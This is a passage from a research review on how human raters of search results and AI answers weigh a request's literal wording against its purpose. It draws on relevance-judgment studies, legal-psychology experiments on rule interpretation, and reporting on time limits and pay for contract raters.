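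*On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bailey and colleagues blamed the outsiders' unfamiliarity with the "task and topic context". The data came from the 2007 Enterprise track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The searches imitated the work of science communicators at CSIRO, an Australian research organization (*The CSIRO Enterprise Search Test Collection*), so outsiders had to guess what would be useful in someone else's job.

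### How Bing's raters compared with its users

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, compared Microsoft's raters with people who had used its search engine, Bing. The standard was about 2.5 million pairs of results that searchers had judged at or near the time of the search. Some searchers were employees or contractors doing their normal searches, and others were members of the public. A rater should score the searcher's preferred result higher.

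| Who judged the results | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers, with minimal training | baseline |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close oversight | +19% |
| Employees, mainly scientists and engineers working on search metrics | +24% |
| GPT-4 | +28% |

Thomas and colleagues don't publish the baseline, which is the accuracy of typical crowd workers, but it has an upper limit because GPT-4 can't have been right more than 100% of the time. Suppose accuracy means the share of pairs put in the right order. Typical crowd workers were then right on at most 78% of pairs if the figures are percentages of the baseline, or at most 72% if they are percentage points. Either way, they failed to match the searcher on more than a fifth of pairs.

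The best crowd workers came close to the employees. Microsoft had both recruited and trained these workers for such tasks, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from training, as was also the case with OpenAI's 2020 raters. The employees resemble the researchers whose choices usually serve as the correct answers in AI projects. GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences slightly better than the employees did, so a rater who matched the employees perfectly could still have improved.

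### How outside raters go wrong

Thomas and colleagues' main example of a systematic mistake involves navigational queries, in which the searcher wants to reach a particular site. Suppose someone types her bank's name because she wants to log in. An encyclopedia article about the bank matches her words as well as the bank's site does, and a rater who thinks the searcher wants information may score it just as highly. Thomas and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

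An older study by Kinney and colleagues comes closest to measuring literal reading. It compared generalist raters with experts on programming and biomedical queries. According to Chouldechova and Mease, the generalists seemed to pay too much attention to how prominently a page displayed the query's words. Sakai and colleagues add that the generalists' labels improved when experts wrote statements explaining what each searcher wanted.

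That improvement suggests the generalists matched words because they lacked knowledge. A rater who doesn't understand an error message can do little except look for it on the page. Telling her to judge by intent would not help much, because she still wouldn't know what a programmer who saw it needed.

### Language models as judges, then and since

GPT-4's lead over Microsoft's employees is now historical, since much newer models have replaced it. Another test by Thomas and colleagues is still useful for thinking about guidelines. They tried 32 versions of GPT-4's instructions and compared its labels with those of TREC judges who had written their own search topics. Every version told the model to consider the searcher's underlying intent. Some also made it score how well the page matched a likely intent, and how trustworthy the page was, before giving an overall score. Adding these two scores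 raised agreement with the judges (kappa) by 0.21 on average.

Thomas and colleagues suspect that working in steps mattered more than the particular questions. They had also found such questions useful with human raters, which fits the Sparrow results on asking about specific rules. But rephrasing the best version of the instructions changed GPT-4's performance unpredictably, with kappa ranging from 0.50 to 0.72.

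Researchers still disagree about using models to judge relevance. The title of *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) states one position. *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments on the TREC Podcast Track* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether models match human judges. In that study, Mansour and colleagues had five models re-judge 18,284 pairs from a collection of transcribed podcasts. They compared the models with TREC's original assessors, so a model that shared the assessors' misreadings would have scored well.

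### Askers change their minds

Sakai and colleagues tested how far the asker's own judgment can serve as the correct answer. Seven researchers wrote 50 search topics based on their own interests and judged 10,333 pages for them. Five students and five professional labelers then judged the same pages. Both groups could read a sentence from each topic's author explaining what that researcher wanted.

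| Who agreed with whom | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Authors and professional labelers | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| Authors and students | 0.44 |
| Students and professional labelers | 0.46 |

The ranges reflect two ways of ordering the pages for the authors. None of the differences was statistically significant. The outsiders agreed with the author about as well as with each other. If both groups had misread the topics in the same way, they should have agreed with each other more than with the author. The authors' explanations may have prevented such a shared misreading.

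The authors then rechecked 218 pages that they had called irrelevant but both outsiders had called relevant. They changed their minds about 46.8%, often saying they didn't know how they had missed the page the first time. For a search about the price of a PlayStation 5, the author judged 14 of the 15 disputed pages relevant on a second look. One problem was that a page could mention the price without being mainly about it.

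This doesn't mean askers are wrong half the time, because the 102 pages they reconsidered were less than 3% of those they had rejected in that part of the study. They also had far fewer pages to read the second time, and knew that two other people had found each one relevant. Still, a user's single quick rating of an answer is an imperfect standard, and when a rater disagrees with it, the user may sometimes be the one who is wrong.

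### Guessing without an explanation

Raters of AI answers seldom get a sentence from the user explaining the request. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, studied 43 search queries that also had no explanation. For each query, two search researchers from a pool of eight re-judged the pages and wrote down what they thought the searcher wanted. Their agreement (kappa) with the original judges on whether pages were relevant was about 0.3, and their agreement with each other ranged from 0.34 to 0.47.

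For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one researcher imagined someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected nearly every page, having imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between them. Both guesses are reasonable, and neither is obviously more literal.

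Another query, "is cdg airport in main paris", is literally a yes-or-no question, but both researchers decided that the searcher wanted a distance or travel time. Even so, agreement among them and the original judge was close to chance, at 0.08. One researcher counted pages as partly relevant if they said only that the airport was near Paris, and the other didn't. Raters can infer the same purpose and still disagree about how well an answer serves it.

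Despite the low agreement, the new judgments produced nearly the same ranking of search systems as the old ones, with a correlation of about 0.9. Rankings were less stable in Sakai and colleagues' study. On one common measure, the correlation with the authors' ranking was 0.74 for the professional labelers and 0.49 for the students. Even a stable ranking offers limited reassurance for AI training, because a reward model can still learn a mistake that many raters share.

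### Showing raters more of the conversation

A conversation can supply some of the missing explanation. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied how much of the conversation raters could see. They asked crowdworkers to judge replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The crowdworkers judged whether a reply was relevant to the request and how useful it was. When judging usefulness, they also saw what the user said next.

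| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first statement of what they wanted | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |

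Raters judged relevance more consistently when they had more context, but they judged usefulness less consistently when they had the full conversation. Siro and colleagues explain that the conversation sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For example, a user might say they planned to watch a film they had earlier said they'd already seen.

Raters with no earlier context also gave more positive labels, apparently because they had no evidence that a recommendation was wrong. They were giving the reply the benefit of the doubt more than falling back on a literal reading. Only about 15% of usefulness labels were the same with no earlier context as with the full conversation, whereas choosing at random among the three possible labels would have produced matches about a third of the time. Raters within each group still agreed fairly well, so people who lack the same information can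 agree on labels they would change if they knew more.

The user's own first statement worked better than GPT-4's version of it. This is a reason for caution about giving raters a model's analysis of what the user wants, although newer models might write better analyses. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the users, so they couldn't tell which labels were correct.

### From queries to longer requests

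A search query is usually only a few words long, so outsiders have to guess much of what the searcher wanted. People can explain more to a chatbot, which should make their purpose easier to recover, but extra detail doesn't remove the disagreement between outsiders and the person who asked. Sakai and colleagues' outsiders had a written explanation and still agreed only moderately with the person who wrote it. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with raters who had written their own requests in full conversations, though the raters had invented many of those requests for the job.

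Longer requests often contain explicit conditions, such as a list of ingredients or a word limit, and a rater has to decide how strictly the user meant each one. This problem is less common in search, where most queries only name a subject or a destination. The search studies are therefore better evidence of how well outsiders guess an unstated purpose than of what they do when a stated condition conflicts with it.

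## Experiments on the letter and the purpose of a rule

Legal scholars and psychologists have studied that conflict. They write a short rule, state its purpose, and ask people about cases where the wording and the purpose lead to different verdicts. Because they design the cases, they know which verdict is literal and can count how often people give it. In most of the experiments, people followed the wording more often than the purpose, but small changes to the questions or incentives affected how often they did so.

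### New shoes and muddy feet

In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) explain the design with the example of John, who puts up a sign banning shoes because he wants to keep his apartment clean. A visitor can violate the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither.

| | The floor gets dirty | The floor stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Visitor wears shoes** | Dirty boots: breaks both | Brand-new shoes: breaks only the wording |
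| **Visitor is barefoot** | Muddy feet: breaks only the purpose | Clean feet: breaks neither |

The new shoes are a case of overinclusion, because the wording forbids something the purpose gives no reason to forbid. The muddy feet are a case of underinclusion, because the wording allows something that defeats the purpose. Both terms come from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer.

In the earlier dinner request, the omelette fried in butter is a case of overinclusion. A recipe that needs three dozen eggs would be a case of underinclusion, because it obeys the word "only" but few people have that many eggs in the fridge.

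Philosophers of law have argued about such cases since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart thought the wording alone showed that the rule covered ordinary cars. Fuller asked whether it also covered a working army truck mounted in the park as a war memorial, and argued that nobody could apply the rule without considering its purpose. Struchiner and colleagues studied this question empirically by asking people whether particular acts broke particular rules.

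### How often people followed the wording

In their second study, 200 volunteers each judged four cases, under rules about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. Volunteers called an act a violation with probability 0.62 when it broke only the rule's wording and 0.22 when it broke only the rule's purpose.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 62% of people read literally. Someone who is strict about rules in general might object to both the new shoes and the muddy feet, and someone easygoing might accept both. Suppose that everyone is literal, purposive, strict or lenient in this sense, and that nobody answers carelessly. Then

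literal + strict = 62%

purposive + strict = 22%

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that literal readers outnumber purposive ones by 40 percentage points. Strict people can't be more than 22% of the total, so the literal share must be between 40% and 62%, and the purposive share between 0% and 22%.

The size of this gap depends partly on how the researchers wrote the cases. They also asked the volunteers to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each act had broken the wording and whether it had defeated the purpose. Cases meant to break the wording scored 3.64 points higher on the first question than cases meant to obey it, but cases meant to defeat the purpose scored only 1.55 points higher on the second than cases that weren't. Many volunteers may therefore have thought the underinclusion cases did little harm, which would make the wording look more influential than it is. Struchiner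 and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for how serious each kind of breach was.

The park rule was an exception to the general pattern, probably because the researchers used a toy car as their overinclusion case and most volunteers didn't think a toy car was a vehicle. Anyone writing items for raters in which a rule's wording and intent diverge would face the same difficulty, because people have to agree on what the words literally require before anyone can tell who followed them.

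An earlier study of 272 volunteers shows that a rule's wording and stated purpose don't fully explain how people judge whether it was broken. In its scenario, a restaurant owner bans dogs after one annoys the customers. The volunteers judged whether each later visitor broke the rule, and rated whether it was a dog and whether it bothered anyone.

| What the customer brought | Said it broke the rule | Was it a dog? (1–7) | Did it bother customers? (1–7) |
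|---|---|---|---|
| A misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| A quiet dog that looked like a toy | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| A guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| A taxidermied dog | 44% | 4.99 | 3.09 |
| A robot dog | 27% | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| A cat | 23% | 1.71 | 3.84 |
| A goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

The volunteers thought that the guide dog and the quiet dog were both clearly dogs, and that neither bothered anyone much. Yet 90% said the quiet dog broke the rule, and only 48% said the guide dog did. They probably knew that restaurants usually admit guide dogs, or thought it would be wrong to turn away a blind customer. People seem to need more than a harmless breach before they disregard a rule's wording. If raters behave similarly, they may excuse an answer that ignores an instruction in order to keep someone safe, but mark down one that departs from an instruction harmlessly, such as by adding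 butter to an omelette.

The effect of a rule's wording can also vary between cases with the same structure. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people either published cases, including the no-shoes rule, or newly written equivalents, such as one that replaced a customer's naughty monkey with a squawking parrot. People agreed more strongly that someone had broken the rule when its wording was violated, by 3.08 points in the published cases and 2.78 in the new ones. The difference is small, and the researchers hadn't expected it, but it is a reason not to treat any single percentage as the human rate of literal reading.

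Nunes and colleagues were mainly interested in language models, which some companies now use instead of raters to judge answers. Like these people, the four models in the study considered both wording and purpose, and gave less weight to wording in the new cases. Replacing raters with such models would therefore not solve the problem.

### Asking about blame as well

Struchiner and colleagues suspected that having to think about the wording and the purpose separately had affected volunteers' verdicts in the first two studies. In a third study, they gave 24 borderline cases to separate groups, each of which answered only one kind of question. In one case, the law forbids sending texts while driving, and a driver dictates a text message to his phone and causes an accident. Across the cases, verdicts on whether someone had broken the rule correlated about as well with judgments of blame (0.61)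 as with judgments of the wording (0.55).

Their fourth study tested the effect of the extra questions directly. The researchers randomly assigned 364 people to judge either overinclusion or underinclusion cases, and also asked some of them whether the person was morally to blame. The table gives their average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 7, that the person had broken the rule.

| | Broke only the wording | Broke only the purpose |
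|---|---|---|
| Not asked about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Also asked about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

People treated the two kinds of breach alike when they weren't asked about blame. Adding that question made them much more willing to say that someone who broke only the wording had broken the rule.

One explanation is that, in ordinary conversation, someone who asks both "Is he to blame?" and "Did he break the rule?" presumably wants two different pieces of information, so people take the second question to be about the wording. Another is that people are reluctant to say that a blameless person broke a rule until they have had a chance to say that he did nothing wrong. The results fit both explanations. Asking people whether the act violated the rule's wording had no comparable effect.

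The finding is less secure than the averages suggest, because the effect was not statistically significant among the 235 participants with legal training, though it went in the same direction. Experiments on quick decisions provide some support, since people in them also gave less literal verdicts when they didn't stop to analyze a case.

Rating forms often ask several questions, and InstructGPT's included one on whether an answer followed the instruction. If raters respond as these volunteers did, adding a question about whether an answer serves the user's purpose could make them judge instruction-following more literally. That would do little harm if the company trained its assistant on the ratings for purpose, but could backfire if it trained on the ratings for instruction-following. The Sparrow results suggested that separate questions help raters notice things, so which ratings the company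 trains on may matter as much as which questions it asks.

### Agreeing with a partner

Hannikainen (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, reports a much larger set of studies, with 5,794 participants and a survey covering 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the rules, a law meant to prevent accidents by punishing any driver whose breath test shows a trace of alcohol. A driver who has just used mouthwash violates the wording of this law but not its purpose, and a driver who has taken ecstasy does the reverse.

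Participants mostly went by the letter, but how strongly varied a lot between countries, because moral judgments influenced their verdicts more in some places than in others. Raters in different countries might therefore differ in how often they read the same guidelines literally or by intent. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople. The legally trained volunteers in Struchiner and colleagues' second study were not more literal, with probabilities of 0.58 and 0.25 compared with 0.62 and 0.22 for the whole group, but most of them were still students.

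The finding most relevant to raters comes from a two-player game without communication. Players kept more closely to the rule's literal meaning when they had an incentive to match their partner's verdict. Hannikainen's explanation is that the wording acts as a focal point, an option that people can expect each other to choose without discussing it. For example, players may disagree about how wrong it is to drive after using mouthwash, but they can all see that the law mentions alcohol.

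Companies often reward raters for agreement, by keeping those who agree with others and dropping those who don't. It is reasonable to infer that this could push raters toward the letter, although nobody appears to have tested it on people who rate AI answers. Suppose two raters each get a bonus for making the same choice on the dinner request. If both try to work out what the user wanted, and each independently settles on the omelette 70% of the time, they will match

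0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time. If both go by the word "only", they will nearly always choose the four-ingredient bake and nearly always get the bonus. They would earn more by reading literally, even if both thought the omelette was the better answer.

However, neither rater can decide how the other will read the request. If she expects him to choose the omelette 70% of the time, her best strategy is to choose it every time, which gives her a 70% chance of the bonus. Always choosing the bake would give her 30%. A reward for agreement encourages raters to choose whatever they think others will choose, which favors the literal answer only if they expect others to be literal. The players in the game apparently did expect this when they had no other guidance.

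Raters sometimes have more than a rule's wording to go on. The raters who judged summaries for OpenAI's 2020 study had to agree with researchers who explained their choices. If those researchers judged by purpose, raters who wanted to keep their jobs had a reason to do the same. Gold items, which check raters against preset answers, can reward either the letter or the purpose, depending on who set the answers and how.

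### Learning a partner's habits

People also seem able to learn from examples whether a partner judges by wording or purpose, and to apply that standard themselves. In an experiment summarized in University of Tartu's *Law's Many Users* (2025), a book of conference abstracts, Salima Issina-Shorman, Hannikainen and Christophe Heintz had 176 people try to match a partner's verdicts. Some had previously succeeded in matching a partner who judged by wording, and others one who judged by purpose. When they worked with the same partner again, those with the literal partner gave more literal verdicts on both the mouthwash and the ecstasy cases.

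A second experiment, with 175 people, tested whether they would apply that standard to a new rule. Those who had worked with a literal partner did, but working with a purposive partner no longer had any effect. This may be because a literal partner teaches people to read the words, which they can do with any rule, while a purposive partner mainly teaches them the purpose of one rule.

The same may be true of raters. A rater for a general assistant might learn from a correction that butter is fine in the omelette, but still mark down an essay for running ten words over a limit that the user meant loosely. Some participants also misunderstood their partner's reasoning. They thought a partner who called the mouthwash driver guilty was strict rather than literal, and one who excused the driver was lenient rather than interested in the rule's purpose. A researcher who tells a rater that the omelette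 was the right choice might likewise teach her only to be more forgiving. Explaining the reason for each correction should help, and so should examples in which a rule's purpose calls for a stricter judgment than its wording does.

Incentives don't always favor the literal reading. In another study from the same University of Tartu collection, Alex Davies and colleagues examined Estonian rules on clearing roads in winter. A contractor on a fixed fee profits more if the rules require less work, while the client gets more for its money if they require more. The researchers found that these interests could influence how people read two clauses.

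Clear wording also helps people agree when nobody is rewarding them for agreeing. Nilsson and Nistotskaya (2025) gave 900 current and former officials from 33 countries a case to decide under either a clear or an ambiguous version of a legal provision. The officials applied the clear version more consistently. This is a reason for a company that wants raters to follow a guideline's purpose to state that purpose as plainly as the rule.

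### Listing features or judging the whole case

Some companies divide a guideline into narrow questions and combine the answers by formula. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same verdicts as asking people to apply the whole rule. They wrote four fictional codes covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

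Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then labeled 2,000 items for each code, with 20 people per item in each of two groups. One group never saw the code and only said whether each of the three features was present. If a worker found any of them, the researchers counted the item as a violation. The other group read the code, judged whether each item violated it, and then chose the features that justified their verdict.

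More items counted as violations in the group that only listed features. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on about 63% of the meals on which workers disagreed most.

Some of this gap could come from errors adding up across features. If people wrongly report a feature 5% of the time, they will wrongly find a violation about 14% of the time under a rule that counts any of three features. But workers who knew they were judging a violation were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features in the four codes. Balagopalan and colleagues also told a third group what the clothes, meals or dogs were for (for example, that they were looking for clothes suitable for an office or school), but its verdicts still differed from those of people applying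 the code.

People who judge a whole case may be asking whether it is the kind of thing the rule is meant to prevent. They may also be reluctant to accuse anyone, since their overall judgments differed mostly by being more lenient, and the experiment had no cases that obeyed a code's wording but defeated its purpose. Either way, a checklist is not a neutral replacement for an overall judgment. It may raise agreement, as rules and rubrics did in several of the projects described earlier, while producing verdicts that the same people would not give if asked directly.

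The result also exposes a weakness in using InstructGPT raters' constraint records to find divergent items. A rater who thinks the butter doesn't matter might record that the omelette satisfied the constraint, and the search would then miss that item. It would be safer to have different people check the constraints, without telling them that anyone would be choosing between the answers.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on both sets of labels, and the differences between the labels carried over into the models. In all four settings, models trained on lists of features found more violations than people did when applying the code. A reward model trained on checklists could be too literal for the same reason, even if every rater filled in the checklist honestly.

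### From prohibitions to rated answers

The 62% rate of literal judgments probably wouldn't hold for raters of AI answers, because Struchiner and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, and a person can say yes without wanting to enforce it. John might agree that his friend's new shoes break the rule and still let her keep them on. A rater can recognize that the omelette breaks the user's constraint and still prefer it. Companies usually ask raters which answer is better, and that is closer to asking John what he would do than asking him whether the shoes break the rule.

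On the other hand, the researchers told the volunteers what each rule was for, an advantage that raters lack. Someone who doesn't know why a user wrote "only" has less reason to look past it. Neither difference can be measured from the published results, so the 62% can't be adjusted for them.

The experiments are probably a better guide to how raters apply a company's guidelines than to how they read users' requests. Struchiner and colleagues point out that following a rule's wording makes decisions predictable, which is valuable when many people have to live by the same rule. Someone who uses the word "only" in a request about dinner doesn't need that predictability. A guideline such as Sparrow's ban on financial advice is much more like a ban on dogs, because many strangers have to apply it in the same way.

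The participants also differed from contract raters. Struchiner and colleagues' volunteers were mostly Brazilians recruited through social media, and many had legal training. Balagopalan and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers were more like contract raters, because they were labeling data for models. But neither group was told to put purpose ahead of wording, as contract raters often are.

In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz (2026) randomly assigned 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners to interpret rules by their plain meaning, by what the drafter would have intended, or by what would make the most reasonable policy. In one case, they had to decide whether leaving plastic water dispensers outdoors counted as littering. Some read that the water was for hikers, and others that it was for drug smugglers.

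His rules were ambiguous, so the results don't show how often people told to follow intent still choose a clear literal meaning. They do show that participants told to follow intention or policy let their sympathy for the person affect their verdict more than those told to follow the plain meaning. The participants had no evidence of what the drafter wanted and had to guess, much as raters have to guess what a user wants. A rater told to judge by intent might assume a better purpose for a user she likes than for one she distrusts.

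Asking raters to explain their choices might not reveal whether sympathy influenced them. Katz found that sympathy affected the legal practitioners' decisions even when their written reasons didn't mention the facts that had aroused it.

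## Time limits and pay: field reports and experiments

Unlike most volunteers in experiments, contract raters often work against a timer and depend on the money. The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure and low pay push raters toward literal readings. Journalists have found very short deadlines at companies that supply raters to Google, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how those deadlines affect the ratings. In experiments, haste made people more literal about the word "some" but less literal about rules, and higher pay mostly increased the amount of work people did rather than its quality.

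### What Google's documents show

The firmest evidence about time limits comes from internal documents. Alba (2023), in the Bloomberg article *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described instructions for raters who reviewed answers from Bard, later renamed Gemini. Deadlines for checking answers could be as short as three minutes. Raters judged helpfulness by six-point guidelines that covered qualities such as specificity, coherence and how recent the information was. They were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not need to check facts rigorously.

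One example in these guidelines comes close to teaching raters to judge by intent. An answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" gave the release year of his film *Moonwalker* as 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called this a minor mistake in the context of the question. Someone asking that question probably doesn't care about the film's release year. But the guidelines also told raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate information, and a rater who applied that instruction literally would mark the answer down. With three minutes per task, she would have little time to look up which instruction mattered more.

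In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its rules on when Gemini raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, could skip tasks. According to Android Authority, under the old guideline, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or math. Under the new one, they were not supposed to skip prompts that required specialized knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* adds that raters could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Google replied that its raters do many kinds of work across its products.

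The change probably encouraged literal reading, although nobody has tested this. In the search study by Kinney and colleagues, generalist raters seemed to rely too much on whether a page displayed the words of a programming or biomedical query. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who gets a niche cardiology question. She can check whether the answer mentions the condition the user named, but she can't easily tell whether it gives the user what they need. Her note helps only if someone reads it and gives her rating less weight.

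### What raters told reporters

Much of the remaining evidence comes from raters' own accounts. Six of Google's contract workers told Alba that their tasks had grown in number and complexity as Google raced to catch up with OpenAI. Contractors described minimal training and pay as low as $14 an hour. They could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, said an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said his employer, Appen, was responsible for performance reviews.

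The Guardian published a longer investigation by Varsha Bansal in September 2025, based on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Casilli (2025) reproduces it in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater, Rachael Sawyer, said she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Another said her employer had cut her limit from 30 minutes to 15. In that time, she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. A third, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then pressed her about speed within days. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

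These limits allow different amounts of thought. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading two 500-word answers takes a little over four minutes. A 15-minute limit would leave almost 11 minutes for checking facts and thinking about the user, while a five-minute limit would leave less than one. Ten minutes isn't obviously too short, since WebGPT's raters took about that long per comparison and matched researchers 74% of the time. But that was their average, so they could use time saved on easy comparisons for harder ones, which a fixed limit doesn't allow.

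One rater told the Guardian that the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently. She also said that when two raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference, and in practice the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their answers. Agreement figures collected after such meetings would overstate how often raters agreed independently. If the more forceful rater read the request more literally, the meeting would also erase the only sign that it had another reading.

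Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97% accurate but forbade them to ask each other too many questions. Even the OpenAI researchers who wrote the guidelines for the 2020 summary project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. A 97% target makes sense only for questions with a clear answer. Raters who can't discuss the unclear ones have little chance of learning a shared standard for them.

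None of these reporters had data on the accuracy of the ratings. Jackson-Artis and others believed hurrying had made their work worse, and they were in a good position to notice, but they couldn't compare their hurried ratings with unhurried ones. People unhappy with a job may also be more willing to talk to a reporter.

Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone. It told the Guardian that ratings are one of many measurements it combines to assess how well its systems work, and that they do not directly affect its models. If so, a shared habit of judging by literal wording among these raters wouldn't directly train Gemini to answer literally, but it could still raise a more literal version's test scores and so influence which version Google releases.

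### When slow work is unpaid

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The sample extends beyond Google's suppliers and includes content moderators and writers as well as raters. It probably overrepresents dissatisfied workers, because the groups recruited participants through social media and worker networks.

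The median wage was $15 an hour. For 69% of respondents, the employer set an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% had skipped a task or passed it on for lack of time, and 33% did so frequently every week. This could bias the data even if raters judge the remaining tasks well, because people are most likely to skip long or confusing requests, where working out what the user meant takes the most effort.

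Some workers said they lost money by being careful. A rater at Telus, another supplier, believed the company paid only for the estimated time, so spending ten minutes on a video estimated at five earned five minutes' pay. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, said that tasks on some projects expired when their maximum time ran out, and the worker got nothing for them.

Such a rule could discourage a rater from thinking about intent. Suppose her rate is $14 an hour and the company pays her for five minutes per comparison, however long she takes. At that pace, she completes 12 comparisons an hour. If she spends two more minutes on each one to work out what the user meant, she completes between eight and nine, and her effective wage falls to $10 an hour. In the earlier example, always reading literally lowered a rater's agreement with the researchers from 75% to 70%.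 Over 100 comparisons, she would therefore work an extra three hours and 20 minutes without pay to match the researchers five more times. Paying by the hour, as OpenAI did in 2020, would remove that penalty unless the employer also set strict speed targets.

According to the Dutch research organization SOMO, crowdwork platforms pay per task, and only if the client approves the result. This gives raters a reason to choose the answer the client is most likely to approve. If the client checks answers against the wording of the guidelines, that will often be the answer that follows them literally.

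Low pay is not universal, however. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised to US residents in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance, they ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. These advertised rates don't account for any unpaid hours workers may spend waiting for tasks. Well-paid work can also have poor conditions. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026), a Business Insider report, describes high pay but chaotic scheduling at Uber's AI training business, based on the accounts of four current and former workers.

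### Does haste make people literal?

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that hurried people read literally. In *Some Utterances Are Underinformative*, Bott and Noveck (2004) asked people whether sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" were true. The sentence is literally true, because "some" doesn't rule out "all". But a person who says "some" usually implies "not all", and on that reading the sentence is false.

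In one of their experiments, people had to answer within either 0.9 or three seconds. Those with less time gave the literal answer 72% of the time, compared with 56% for those with more. *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load* (De Neys and Schaeken, 2007) found a similar but smaller effect. People memorized a pattern of dots while judging such sentences, and those given a harder pattern gave more literal answers. Both results suggest that people start with the literal meaning and need some effort to add what the speaker implied.

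Later studies cast doubt on that explanation. Grodner and colleagues (2010) tracked listeners' eye movements and found that they could understand "some" as "not all" without a measurable delay. Van Tiel, Pankratz and Sun (2019) tested other words and found that the implied meaning took longer to understand for some, but not for words such as "scarce". They argued that the extra time came from handling negative information like "not all", rather than from going beyond the literal meaning in general.

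Marty, Chemla and Spector (2013) found that people under memory load were more likely to read a number as exact. This is the opposite of what we would expect if load simply made people literal, because on a common view in linguistics, "three" literally means "at least three" and listeners infer "exactly three". A hurried rater might likewise treat "a 200-word summary" as a demand for exactly 200 words. Most people would call her reading literal, though in the linguists' sense she would be adding to the literal meaning.

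### Quick verdicts on rules

Time pressure seemed to make people less literal when they judged whether someone had broken a rule. In Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues' *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), 359 people judged short cases about rules such as a ban on shoes in an apartment. Each case gave the rule, its purpose and what someone did, with each sentence shown for five seconds. About half the participants then had four seconds to say whether the person had broken the rule. The others had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

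| What the person's act broke | Called a violation within 4 seconds | Called a violation after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The wording and the purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Only the wording | 52% | 67% |
| Only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

Time made almost no difference when the wording and purpose agreed. When they conflicted, people who had to wait gave more literal verdicts than people in a hurry. Literal readers outnumbered purposive ones by 41 percentage points among those who waited (67 minus 26), compared with 9 points among those in a hurry (52 minus 43).

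Nunes and colleagues reanalyzed these data to estimate the effects of wording and purpose separately. Among people in a hurry, violating a rule's wording raised the probability of a "yes" by 0.476, and defeating its purpose raised it by 0.386. After the delay, the figures were 0.657 and 0.242. Wording had more influence after a delay in both analyses. The drop in the influence of purpose is less certain, because it was significant in the reanalysis but not in the model that Flanagan and colleagues had specified in advance, which measured effects on the odds of a "yes" instead of its probability.

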